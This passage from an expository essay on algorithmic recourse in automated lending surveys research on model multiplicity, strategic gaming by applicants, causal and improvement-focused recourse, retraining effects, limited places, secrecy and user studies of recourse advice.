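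A later paper, *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2025), compared four ways of settling the conflicts. The four methods form two equivalent pairs, and one pair can return counterfactuals that no model supports.

### One model, several answers

Advice can also vary for a single model, because different methods search for different things. Pawelczyk and colleagues give an example from Give Me Some Credit, in which one model refused a 36-year-old with several late payments. A nearest-profile search recommended reducing the number of payments that were 30 to 59 days late from three to 2.77, and having minus 0.13 property loans. Ustun and colleagues' method recommended one fewer payment in that category but two more that were 60 to 89 days late. The method that stays close to real profiles recommended no late payments and a slightly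 higher income.

The effort required also varies. In Black and colleagues' tests on the same German credit network, the average change ranged from 1.02 to 7.15, depending on the method.

This gives the lender a choice that applicants can't see. Under the savings rule alone, it could truthfully tell the invented applicant to save $23,400, earn $35,000 more or pay on time for a year. A lender that sells savings accounts might prefer to recommend saving, and one that wants fewer repeat applications might use a method that gives more demanding advice. Testing the advice on the model wouldn't reveal this choice, because every option is valid. A regulator could limit the choice by requiring the lender to choose its method and measure of effort before it sees any applications, or to show each applicant several options.

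### Is the choice of model arbitrary or useful?

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that multiplicity makes individual decisions harder to justify but also lets developers pursue other goals without losing accuracy.

Such decisions can be called arbitrary because a lender can't cite accuracy as its reason for choosing one model over an equally accurate one that would have approved the applicant. Lenders could reply that they have to draw a line somewhere, and that a person just below it has no right to whichever rule suits them best. That is a reasonable defence of a single refusal, but it is weaker when the lender also gives advice, because the invented applicant might spend nearly four years saving to satisfy a rule that the lender had no particular reason to choose.

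Marx and colleagues recommend reporting multiplicity alongside a model's error rate, and considering approving people when good models disagree about them. They don't think tie-breaking will always narrow the choice to one model. When they used racial equality in accuracy as a second criterion on the rearrest data, 102 models were still within a percentage point of the best.

Choosing among equally accurate models could help applicants directly, because the models can differ greatly in how much a person must change to get a better decision. Ustun and colleagues found that the median cost of recourse nearly doubled between models with almost no change in error. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that lenders, landlords and employers should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models, because equally accurate alternatives almost always exist. The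 same reasoning would support a duty to look for models that offer easier recourse.

Ganesh and colleagues tested a related use of this freedom. When a lender updates its model, it can train several candidates and deploy the one that honours the most past advice. If a randomly chosen candidate would honour a person's advice with probability p, the chance that at least one of k candidates would do so is

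1 − (1 − p)^k

With five candidates, a 50% chance becomes 97%, a 20% chance becomes 67%, and a 5% chance becomes 23%. The formula assumes that the candidates are independent random draws from all the good models, and that the lender can pick a different model for each person, though in practice it must pick one for everyone.

In tests on 36 datasets, picking the best of 10 candidate models kept more advice valid than picking one at random, and picking the best of 100 kept even more. The gains were largest where a moderate share of the advice would have stayed valid under a random pick. Even with the best candidate, some advice often became invalid, and candidates with similar success rates could keep advice valid for different people. The lender would then have to make another arbitrary choice about whose effort to reward.

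Still, model selection seems a better use of effort than making all the advice more demanding. Ganesh and colleagues found that more durable advice generally pushed people towards profiles typical of the majority and widened the gap in effort between groups. With some methods, the gap kept growing after the advice had stopped becoming more reliable. Model selection would also make a binding promise easier to keep, because the lender would need to make exceptions only for people the new model still refused. But it helps only at that lender, while more durable advice may also work at others.

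Choosing among good models has limits. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Allocation Multiplicity* that all of the models may treat certain qualified people as risky, so switching between them wouldn't help those people. A model also isn't necessarily easier for everyone. The income rule would cut the raise the invented applicant needs from $35,000 to $16,700, but increase the savings she needs to add from $23,400 to $50,000. A lender choosing between the two rules would first have to find out whether its refused applicants are more likely to be able to earn more or to save more.

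## Does recourse encourage gaming or real improvement?

Whichever rule the lender picks, people can meet it by becoming better able to repay, or merely by looking better on paper. Most recourse methods don't distinguish between the two, because they check only whether the model would approve the new profile. Gaming can leave the lender with bad loans and borrowers with debts they can't afford. It can also make the advice out of date for everyone else, because a lender that starts losing money will change its rule.

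### Rules that people respond to

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe automated decisions as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant:

1. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people.
2. Contestant sees the rule and may change his data, at a cost.
3. Jury applies the rule to the changed data, but succeeds only if the decision is right for the original data.

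The contestant gets 1 for being accepted and −1 for being rejected, minus the cost of any change. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, so the contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2.

Their example is a school that admits students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which is a good predictor of success at school. Parents who find this out can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. This illustrates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their goal.

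Jury can plan for this. Suppose all the invented lender's applicants can borrow up to $25,000 for a week, raising their scores by up to 7.5 points, and think the lender's loan is worth the trouble. With the threshold at 10, the lender would approve everyone whose real score is at least 2.5. If it raised the threshold to 17.5, it would approve exactly the people whose real score is at least 10. But someone with a real score of 12 would then have to borrow about $18,400 for a week to get a loan they already deserved.

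Hardt and colleagues found a fast way to compute nearly optimal rules for some kinds of cost, including the cost of buying extra books. For costs in general, they proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method is fast on every large case. Their approach also beat a standard classifier in a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when spammers gamed the system only a little.

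Judging people by their original data makes sense if nothing they do can change the outcome being predicted. That assumption is reasonable when someone buys books and never reads them, but not when someone budgets carefully for a year. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops the assumption, so the learning method has to predict both how people will change their data and how those changes will affect the true outcome.

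### Telling the two apart

If the invented applicant borrowed $23,400 from her brother for the week of her application, she would be gaming the rule. If she went a year without missing a payment by spending less, that would be a real improvement. But if her brother paid her bills for that year instead, the lender's file would look the same, even though she would be no better at managing on her own income.

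Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a rule f encourages as

I(f) = the average of Y after people respond to f − the average of Y before

where Y is the true outcome, such as repayment. If I(f) is above zero, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, they say that it encourages gaming.

Whether a rule encourages improvement depends on whether the behavior it rewards causes the quality it is meant to detect. In one paper's example, a company screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Rewarding contributions encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers. But if skilled engineers simply contribute more, persuading others to contribute won't make them more skilled. Data on past applicants generally aren't enough to determine which is true.

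Miller and colleagues proved that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement must also be able to work out which features cause which. Their proof uses a hypothetical procedure that always finds a rule that encourages improvement if one exists. To learn which of two linked features, A and B, causes the other, a designer treats B as the outcome and lets people change only A. If the procedure finds a rule that improves B, then A causes B; otherwise, B causes A. Repeating this for every linked pair would reveal the direction of every effect. The proof assumes that people can always improve an outcome by changing one of its causes. It doesn't rule out good incentives, since a lender could run experiments to learn about causes.

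A rule that uses only a symptom of the true outcome can also encourage improvement, if the easiest way to change the symptom is to change its cause. Most people would probably find it easier to fix their budget than to get a relative to pay their bills for a year, so rewarding a clean payment record should mostly encourage better budgeting. A bank balance on a single day is much easier to fake, and rewording an application so that a language model rates it higher may be easier still.

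The word "gaming" usually reflects the point of view of whoever runs the system. Miller and colleagues cite others who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to gain some control over decisions about them. That argument is easier to accept when the rule is unfair than when the applicant ends up with a loan she can't repay.

### Choosing what to disclose

A lender can influence which changes people make by choosing what to tell them. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, studied a lender that prepares a short list of profiles it would approve and shows each refused applicant one of them. People make the change if the benefit outweighs the cost. The lender gains, on average,

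P(repays | profile) − γ

from each person it approves, where γ (gamma) is the chance of repayment at which it breaks even.

The lender shows an applicant the profile with the highest chance of repayment among those she would be willing to work towards, even if another would take less effort. If she would accept a target of either 11 or 13, the lender tells her only about 13. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that this is better for her in the long run because she is less likely to default. This may be true, but she might reasonably want to choose the target herself.

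The list is short so that nobody can reconstruct the whole rule by posing as many different applicants. Finding the best list of a given length is NP-hard, but repeatedly adding the most valuable profile achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain.

The lender can also choose its rule and its list together. It may then refuse people it could have lent to profitably, because refusal will push them towards a better profile within their reach. In tests on LendingClub loans and credit-card data, choosing the list alone and choosing it with the rule both earned more than giving no explanations or recommending the easiest changes. On the credit-card data, however, choosing better explanations without changing the rule did not raise most people's chance of repayment. The short list also left out people over 60 until the researchers reserved places on it for each age group.

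These results assume that people who reach a profile repay as often as those who already had it. An applicant with $33,400 in the bank would count as equally safe whether she had saved the money or borrowed most of it. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that this assumption will often be false. Their results show that disclosure can be worthwhile when people really improve, but not that it is worthwhile when people game the rule.

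### Aiming at the true outcome

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, change the goal of the search. Their method looks for the easiest action that is likely to produce a good true outcome:

minimise over a: cost(a, x)

subject to: P(Y_after = 1 | do(a), x) is at least t

Here x describes the person as she is now, and a is an action. The expression do(a) means she carries out the action, with side effects predicted by a structural causal model. Y_after = 1 means the true outcome is good, and t is the required confidence level.

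Suppose the invented applicant has a 60% chance of repaying a loan. Borrowing from her brother would leave it at 60%, while a year of spending less and paying her own bills would raise it to 85%. If borrowing takes less effort and t is 80%, the methods give different advice:

| Method | What the advice must achieve | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The current model approves the new profile | Borrow $23,400 for a week |
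| Causal recourse | The current model probably approves her once side effects are counted | Borrow $23,400 for a week |
| ICR | She will probably repay | Spend less and pay her own bills for a year |

König and colleagues give the example of a model that uses symptoms to predict whether hospital visitors have Covid. The first two methods might recommend cough drops, which would change the prediction by hiding a cough, without making the visitor any less infectious. ICR recommends only actions that affect the risk of infection, such as vaccination.

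Another option is to make the model rely less on features that people can game, but this can reduce its accuracy. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives the example of a car insurer whose model predicts lower risk for minivan owners because careful drivers tend to buy minivans. Buying one won't make a reckless driver careful, but ignoring the type of car would lose useful information about existing owners. The insurer can keep the type of car in the model and leave it out of the advice.

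ICR doesn't require the current model to approve the improved applicant. König and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that the requirement would be redundant if the model's predictions reflected the improvement. If they didn't, the requirement would rule out a good option because of a flaw in the model. König and colleagues propose judging returning applicants with a new model that uses their data from both before and after the change.

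The individual version of the method needs the full causal equations and uses everything known about the person. The group version needs only the causal graph, but it averages over people who match the person on features that the action doesn't affect. For vaccination, the group version could use a visitor's postcode but not their symptoms. Both versions require knowing what causes the true outcome, which is hard for a lender to learn because it sees repayments only from people it approved.

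ICR also fits well with a binding promise to approve people who follow a lender's recommendations. Without a promise, people may spend months on changes that don't count under the next model. But a lender that promises to approve people who game its model makes what König and colleagues call "a binding commitment to misclassification". A promise to reward improvement is much easier to keep, since an accurate model should approve most people who have improved anyway.

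### How good advice can lead to more mistakes

Even real improvement can make a lender's decisions less accurate. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) compared a model's error rate with and without recourse in two extreme cases. In the *compliant* case, people who reach a new profile become as likely to repay as others with that profile. In the *defiant* case, their chance of repaying doesn't change.

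Imagine 100 people who were refused loans, each with a 10% chance of repaying. Refusing them all is a mistake for about 10 of them. Now suppose they all follow advice that takes them exactly to the decision boundary, and the lender approves them all. If the model is as accurate as possible and both kinds of mistake count equally, the boundary is set at a 50% chance of repaying. In the compliant case, following the advice really raises each person's chance to 50%, so about 50 of the approvals are mistakes. In the defiant case, each person's chance stays at 10%, so about 90 are mistakes.

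More generally, the error rate in the compliant case rises by

½ × P(refused and acts) − P(refused, acts, and would have repaid anyway)

In a simulated example where everyone followed the advice, the error rate rose from about 10% to 31% in the compliant case and 50% in the defiant case. The compliant result depends on two conditions:

- The advice takes people to the boundary and no further, as advice that asks for the smallest change does.
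- The model is accurate enough that the people who act would mostly have defaulted, and its boundary lies close to where repayment and default are equally likely.

Some methods aim past the boundary, but Fokkema and colleagues reply that these methods ignore the chance of repayment, so they avoid the problem only by luck. ICR avoids part of the problem by design. If it raised everyone's chance of repaying to 80%, the lender would be wrong about 20 of the 100, which is much better than 50 but worse than the original 10.

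The error rate is a questionable measure of harm, though, because it treats correctly refusing someone as equal to giving them a loan they repay. In the compliant example, 100 more people get loans, of whom 50 repay and 50 default. If the lender breaks even at a 50% chance of repayment, it is no worse off on average. Fokkema and colleagues are right that default harms borrowers too, and whether recourse does more good than harm depends on how bad default is compared with refusal. They acknowledge that their conclusions might change if lenders and borrowers valued the outcomes differently.

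They also considered a lender that raises its threshold in advance because it knows it will have to offer recourse, like the lender whose applicants could borrow $25,000. In the defiant case, its decisions and error rate are the same as without recourse, so everyone's extra effort achieves nothing. In the compliant case, the same people get loans as without recourse, but some have to become safer borrowers first. This lowers the error rate, but recourse no longer gets a loan for anyone who would otherwise have been refused.

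Fokkema and colleagues then tested several models on real data. The table shows error rates on a census dataset when the advice was generated with Wachter and colleagues' method.

| Model | Without recourse | With recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 21% | 30% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 15% | 5% |
| Decision tree | 25% | 23% |
| Naive Bayes | 18% | 76% |
| Largest neural network | 16% | 38% |

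The error rate rose in most of the tests, but not all. The exceptions may be tests where the model did little better than guessing about the people it refused. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the results varied too much to tell whether recourse helped. Nobody followed the advice in these tests. The researchers assumed that people would, and used a separate model to estimate what the true outcomes would have been.

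### When the model learns from people who followed the advice

Retraining can invalidate advice even if nothing else in the economy changes, because the people who follow the advice become part of the new training data. Suppose many applicants borrow money for a week to raise their savings. Savings would then predict repayment less well, and the lender might cut the weight on savings from 3 to 1. With $33,400 in the bank, the invented applicant would score 3.34 instead of 10.02. Someone with the same income and missed payments who had spent years saving that money would also drop to 3.34.

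In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) call advice *performatively valid* if it still works after this kind of retraining. If the original model would approve someone who followed the advice, then the best model for a mixture, in any proportion, of old applicants and people who acted on the advice must approve them too.

They proved that, if no hidden factor affects several features at once, advice can fail this test in only two ways. Both involve *effect variables*, which are consequences of the true outcome. One way is to recommend changing an effect variable directly. For example, a company might advise software engineering applicants to be more active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Applicants could use tools that post automatic updates every day, and the company's next model would then ignore GitHub activity. A master's degree should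 keep its value because people learn something by earning it.

More surprisingly, the advice can also fail when it recommends a real cause of success. This happens when an effect variable influences who gets the advice or what it recommends. In the paper's example, people's unobserved "autonomy" is spread evenly from 0 to 1. People without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and people with one are qualified if it is above 0.45. Among people without degrees, only the qualified are active on GitHub. Everyone with a degree is active, so their activity doesn't show whether they are qualified.

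The model accepts everyone with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified, and refuses people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity. Suppose the refused people all get degrees. The degree does help, but only 18% of them become qualified, because the model had refused exactly the people with low autonomy. If they make up 20% of the new training data, the share of degree holders who are qualified falls to about 43%, and the new model refuses all degree holders, including those who had degrees from the start.

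With a target of 50%, the individual version of ICR wouldn't recommend the degree, because it would calculate an 18% chance of success. The group version would recommend it, because the group's average chance is 55%. Information about individuals can therefore matter even when a recommendation targets a real cause of the outcome.

König and colleagues identified two situations in which advice is safe as long as it avoids changing effect variables directly:

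- Unobserved influences are drawn afresh before the person reapplies, as a patient's mood might be on a different day.
- These influences stay the same, but a person's data reveal just as much about them after the change as before. This is true of many simple models, including linear ones with added noise.

The researchers compared counterfactual explanations, causal recourse and ICR in five kinds of simulation and a college-admissions example based on real data. In the college example, when advice came from either of the first two methods, the acceptance rate among people who had followed it fell by nearly 80% after the model was retrained. With ICR, acceptance rates didn't change in any of the tests. However, the researchers made effect variables easier to change so that the first two methods would recommend them. The results therefore show how badly such advice can fail, but they don't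 measure how often it would fail in practice.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied this process over repeated rounds of retraining in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*. Their example of gaming is opening dummy credit-card accounts to raise a credit score. In each round, the lender fits a linear model and recommends actions. People carry out these actions, and a causal graph determines how their features and true outcomes change. The lender then refits the model. The model is *stable* if refitting produces the same model.

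They proved that repeated refitting approaches a stable rule if

κ < γ / (β × Λ)

In this formula, κ (kappa) is larger when changes are easier to make, so people respond more strongly. Λ (lambda) is larger when actions are easier to take or have stronger effects on other features and on the true outcome. γ and β describe the shape of the loss that the lender minimises in training. If people respond too strongly, each new rule may change their behaviour so much that the next rule is very different.

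They tested this on a partly artificial loan dataset and on records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan. On the loan data, the model never settled under full refitting when κ was 5 or more, but updating it in small steps brought it steadily closer to a stable rule. On the Taiwanese data, refitting settled within a few rounds at every κ they tried. The formula guarantees this only for κ below about 0.00000001, which is far too strict for a lender to use in judging when retraining is safe.

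Stable rules also had lower prediction losses than a model that ignored people's responses, and the advantage grew as those responses became stronger. Like ICR, the method needs a known causal graph. In the tests, equations fitted to the data generated the true outcome after each action, so the results can't show whether real borrowers would game less.

### When places are limited

Advice can fail even if everyone who follows it improves and the scoring rule never changes. Suppose the invented lender can fund only 100 loans, and 100 applicants meet its threshold of 10. A year later, so many refused applicants have raised their scores that 100 people score at least 12. The lender then raises its threshold to 12, and the applicant's clean record, worth 11, is no longer enough.

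*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studied this problem on four real and two artificial datasets, usually with places for 40% of people. Following advice based on the old threshold took effort but got hardly any more refused people accepted than doing nothing, because the people already accepted had scores at least as high and there were enough of them to fill every place.

Jabbari's method predicts how far its own advice will raise the threshold, then chooses whom to advise and what score each person should aim for:

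minimise: average cost − λ × the share of refused people who are later accepted

A larger λ puts more weight on getting people accepted. Giving each person their own target got the most people accepted but demanded more effort. In one test on income data, the typical person who received advice needed an effort of 0.73, out of a maximum of 0.75, compared with 0.59 when everyone had the same target. Allowing more effort didn't always help much. In another test, personal targets got 51% of refused people accepted with an average effort of 1.11, while a common target got about as many accepted with an average of 0.61.

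Choosing whom to advise can prevent wasted effort. On one artificial dataset, advising everyone who could reach their target, instead of a selected group, raised the share of people accepted only from 13.9% to 14.4%, but more than doubled the effort spent by people who were still refused. Selection can be unequal, though. On the Adult dataset, the selection method advised 84% of the eligible men and 67% of the eligible women, and men's chances of acceptance rose by about twice as much as women's.

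If there are places for 40% of people, at most two thirds of those first refused could be accepted, and only by displacing everyone accepted before. Jabbari's measure of success doesn't count these losses. It also covers only one round, and people who lose their place might respond by raising their own scores. Displacement is a bigger problem for universities with a fixed number of places than for lenders that can raise more money. A lender that can't raise more would have to limit its binding promises, or it could owe more loans than it can fund.

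### Should the rule be secret?

Secrecy makes gaming harder. If the applicant doesn't know how much savings count or when the lender checks them, she can't tell how much to borrow or for how long. Chen and Vorobeychik (2025) point out in *To Give or Not to Give?* that advice on how to improve also reveals information about the rule, which helps people manipulate it, especially if they share what they learn. They show that a lender acting in its own interest will often withhold recourse for this reason, which leaves the population, and sensitive groups in particular, worse off. Subsidising recourse makes lenders more willing to offer it and reduces this harm.

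Hardt and colleagues call secrecy an unreliable defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. But they accept that some models may need secrecy to stay accurate. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez found that disclosure was still worthwhile when applicants often saw each other's explanations. They assumed that nobody games the rule, so their result doesn't address Chen and Vorobeychik's concern.

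In their 2021 paper, König and colleagues suggest that people who want to check or contest a decision should get explanations of how the model works, while those seeking recourse should get only advice that leads to improvement. This can't keep the rule secret, because anyone could ask for the fuller explanation. But the lender would guarantee approval only for improvement, so people who gamed the rule would risk being rejected.

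Better measurement can also reduce the need for secrecy. If the invented lender used average savings over the past 26 weeks instead of the balance on one day, borrowing $23,400 for a week would raise the applicant's average by only $900 and her score by 0.27. A year of on-time payments is already hard to fake, so hiding the advice to make them would do little to protect the lender, and the applicant might spend the year working on the wrong thing.

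## Can people act on the recourse they are given?

People often can't act on the recourse they are given, because a lender's data leave out much of what determines whether someone can follow its advice. A person who cares for a parent may be unable to work more hours, and a person facing eviction may be unable to wait a year.

Researchers seldom run user studies to check whether people can act on the recourse they are given. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 100 studies of counterfactual methods, of which only 21% included any user evaluation and only 7% used one to compare methods. Most studies instead score advice with a distance formula, assuming that people will accept and act on whatever requires the smallest change.

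*Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) tested that assumption with 362 people. Whether they accepted advice did not correlate with its distance. They were most willing to act on the advice with the shortest distance, but distance made no difference among the rest. A distance formula may therefore identify the most appealing option but be no use for ranking the others. Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima (2025), in *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection*, responded by proposing a formula that also accounts for how relevant each feature is to the decision.

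### Does specific advice lead to better choices?

Upadhyay and Lakkaraju, who had helped design ROAR, later questioned whether counterfactuals are the right form for advice. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), they and Gajos had online participants play career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student's résumé showed up to five stars in each of four skills. After reading a letter that explained the refusal, the participant chose up to four courses, each worth one star, from a timetable covering three semesters. Participants had to try to get the student an internship as early as possible, because the students were short of money and risked eviction. The model that judged the résumés was linear and didn't use the timetable as an input.

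In the first experiment, with 100 people, the letter gave either a counterfactual (the nearest résumé that would have succeeded) or a list of the three most important skills in order, much like the principal reasons an American lender gives. In half the tasks, the student could finish the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. In the other half, those courses took three semesters, although a different set of courses would have won the place in two. The second experiment, also with 100 people, compared the list with a bar chart showing how much each skill counted. The third, with 102 people, compared the list with a pair of counterfactuals.

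In each cell below, the left figure is for the explanation named in that row and the right figure is for the list. The semester figures are averages across successful plans, so they can range from 2 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Explanation | Students accepted | Semesters, timetable fits | Semesters, timetable clashes | Preferred it to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
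| Bar chart | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

A single counterfactual got no more students accepted than the list did, and most people followed it even when it clashed with the timetable. Two counterfactuals got more students accepted than the list. They also saved time when one of them fitted the timetable (2.13 semesters, against 2.34 with the list), but not when neither did.

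When participants described their choices, those who had seen the list mentioned time more often. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that a specific recommendation draws attention away from whatever it leaves out, and that no lender's data will cover everything that matters to an applicant. They want researchers to try other kinds of explanation, and to offer several counterfactuals when they do use them.

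The invented applicant could make the same mistake. Suppose she needs the loan soon and has a car she could sell for $10,000. In three months, one of her missed payments will drop out of the twelve-month window. If she sold the car by then, she would have one missed payment and $20,000 in savings, and would score exactly 10. But if the lender tells her only that a clean record would have scored 11, she might wait the full year.

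This experiment is a good warning about single recommendations but weak evidence for lists. Every skill helped, every course added exactly one star, and the list gave the model's true ranking. Cheon and colleagues found that lists from lending models often name nothing that would reverse the refusal. Participants had only a few cents at stake, and someone facing eviction might look harder for a faster route. A method that had the timetable as an input could have recommended the two-semester plan.

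### What do people value in advice?

In each experiment, about three quarters of participants preferred the more detailed explanation, including in the experiments where it led to slower plans. So ratings can't replace tests of what people do, but they can show what makes advice seem worth following.

Domnich, Välja and colleagues asked 206 people to rate 30 pieces of counterfactual advice on eight measures, including satisfaction. They took the advice from real methods and altered some of it to widen the range of quality. One piece, for example, involved changing the person's place of birth. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, then excluded 10 unreliable respondents and used the other seven ratings to predict satisfaction. The last column shows how much predicted satisfaction changes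 when a rating rises by one point and the others stay the same.

| Measure | What people judged | Average rating | Effect on satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether it explains well how to get another outcome | 3.02 | – |
| Trust | Whether the changes would work | 3.16 | +0.36 |
| Feasibility | Whether the changes are realistic | 3.27 | +0.36 |
| Completeness | Whether it explains enough | 3.38 | +0.17 |
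| Complexity | From too simple (−2) to too complex (+2) | −0.26 | +0.08 |
| Consistency | Whether its parts fit together | 3.69 | +0.07 |
| Fairness | Whether it avoids bias and sensitive features | 3.89 | +0.02 |
| Understandability | Whether the wording is clear | 4.82 | −0.07 |

All the measures except complexity run from 1 to 6. Feasibility is close to actionability, and trust is a person's guess about validity, so the two qualities that mattered most to raters correspond to two of the requirements for usable recourse. The seven ratings together explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without trust and feasibility, the other five explained 58%.

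Trust came out as important partly because the trust question (whether the advice "would bring about the desired outcome") is nearly the same as the satisfaction question (whether it "explains how to reach a different outcome"). Most of the ratings also rose and fell together, which suggests that people formed one overall impression of each piece of advice. Every scenario they rated as unfair also scored low on satisfaction, so the tiny figure for fairness doesn't mean that they ignored it.

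Other studies let people shape the advice. In tests of *GAM Coach* (2023), an interactive tool, 41 participants set their own limits on what the advice could change. Their limits on the same feature varied widely, and 32 participants tried out hypothetical values even though the task didn't require it. Budde and colleagues review more experiments. In one, people found it less frustrating to rule out changes or set acceptable ranges, but more demanding to rank their priorities. In another, *Personalizing explanations in AI-based decisions* (Uth, Valera and colleagues, 2025), people were more satisfied when they could state preferences, but advice that followed those preferences didn't consistently make them more satisfied. People may value being asked for its own sake, so their satisfaction doesn't prove that the advice is better.

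None of these studies followed people from a real refusal to a second application. For example, *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes a pilot in which 12 university students played invented loan applicants. Such studies can measure whether advice sounds possible, but not whether anyone follows it for a year. Lenders could find out by recording what happens to the people they advise.

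### Adding personal constraints

Budde and colleagues distinguish two kinds of personal limit. A *hard constraint* rules a change out, as when a carer can't work more hours, while a *soft constraint* only makes a change less welcome. In an example from *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (2023), a borrower wants 80% of the effort to come from changing the length of her loan and 20% from changing its amount.

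Budde and colleagues would ask for these limits before computing any advice. People could sort features into those they can and can't change, rank the ones they can change by difficulty, or give each a difficulty score. The search then becomes

minimise over a: the sum over features i of w_i × cost_i(a)

subject to: the model approves the resulting profile, and a changes only features this person can change

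Here a is the plan and w_i is how hard this person finds it to change feature i. The resulting profile must also be realistic.

The best advice for the invented applicant can depend on facts that aren't in the lender's data. The median-deviation measure rates the effort of clearing her missed payments at 2 units, earning $35,000 more at 2.8, and saving $23,400 more at about 2.9, so the advice is to clear the payments. If her pay is irregular and she finds paying on time twice as hard as the formula assumes, the effort of clearing them rises to 4 and the advice becomes to earn more. If she also has no way to earn more, the advice becomes to save more.

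Hard constraints can quickly leave people with no options. Budde and colleagues tested this on simulated loan data with four changeable features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They let each person change only a random subset of these and compared two methods. One searched exhaustively, using the true causal equations, and accepted only realistic profiles, meaning those at least as common in the data as the person's current one. The other, a neural network called iCARMA, was much faster but favoured realistic profiles without requiring them.

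| Features each person could change | Exhaustive search: valid | iCARMA: valid | iCARMA: realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With two features left, the exhaustive search found no plan for almost half the people. iCARMA found a plan for nearly everyone, but more than half of the resulting profiles were unrealistic. The average cost of successful plans barely changed, so a lender that reported only cost would miss the problem.

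Soft constraints caused fewer problems. When people ranked all four features, the exhaustive search succeeded just as often as before, and the share of people it told to change their least preferred feature fell from 61% to 44%. For iCARMA that share fell from 85% to 3%, though its profiles became less realistic. But a ranking doesn't show whether a person's least preferred change is hard or impossible. If it is impossible, advice to make it is worthless rather than just unwelcome, so a form that asks only for rankings could make a system look much more helpful than it is. Budde and colleagues generated all these preferences at random, and real people's limits may be less random.

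### Unequal recourse burden

Two groups with equal approval rates can still face an *unequal recourse burden*, meaning that refused people in one group have to do more to get approved. Suppose the invented lender approves 60% of carers and 60% of everyone else, but refused carers typically score 4 while other refused applicants typically score 9. If they changed only their savings, the carers would need another $20,000 and the others about $3,400. The burden can differ even when scores are identical, because a carer who can't raise her income has fewer ways to make up the same shortfall.

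Budde and colleagues simulated this second kind of difference. They gave each person in the loan data a race at random, so race affected neither their finances nor the model's decision. Everyone could change only two features. People with a "privileged" profile could mostly change income and savings, while the rest could mostly change the amount or duration of the loan. When 90% of white people and 5% of non-white people had the privileged profile, non-white people got advice that took more effort to follow and was less realistic.

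Recourse already took more effort for women than for men in these data, because gender influenced other features. Limiting everyone to two features widened that gap even when the researchers assigned the profiles at random, and the gap widened further when they gave the privileged profile to the top quarter of earners. When they linked the profiles to race, non-white women fared worst.

The researchers decided who could change what, so these results can't show how large such gaps are in real lending. But assuming that everyone can change the same things could cause an auditor to miss a racial gap entirely, as these results demonstrate.

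Better searching won't help someone who has no workable option. Budde and colleagues suggest that governments or other institutions could take on part of the burden. For example, if a scheme matched savings dollar for dollar, the carers would have to save only half of the $20,000 they need. Such help would give people a reason to exaggerate their limits. They have less reason to do so when they only receive advice, because lying is likely to make the advice worse.

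### The moral case against recourse

Unequal burdens lend weight to the complaint that recourse shifts work onto the person refused. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh develop that complaint into a broader argument:

1. A refusal has many true counterfactual explanations, perhaps thousands if the model is complex.
2. Recourse methods select the ones a person could act on, and may leave out the main reason for the refusal.
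3. Telling people what to change implies that the refusal is their responsibility, which is reasonable only if the system is fair and reliable.
4. Many systems are neither, and some refusals reflect wider social injustice.
5. Deciding what someone could act on requires assumptions about their time, money, opportunities and values.
6. With so many explanations available and such loose criteria, an institution can pick whichever suits it.

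This is why they put understanding first. They call the practice in the last step *explanation hacking*, after "p-hacking", in which scientists reanalyse data until a result looks significant.

They illustrate the third step with a fire that spreads through an apartment building because the landlord used flammable materials that broke safety rules. The fire might not have spread if the tenants had put fountains along the walls instead of furniture and books. Tenants could even act on this in their next apartment, but it is an absurd explanation of the fire. For the fifth step, they point out that advice to cut "non-essential" spending involves a judgment about whether church donations and family gatherings are essential.

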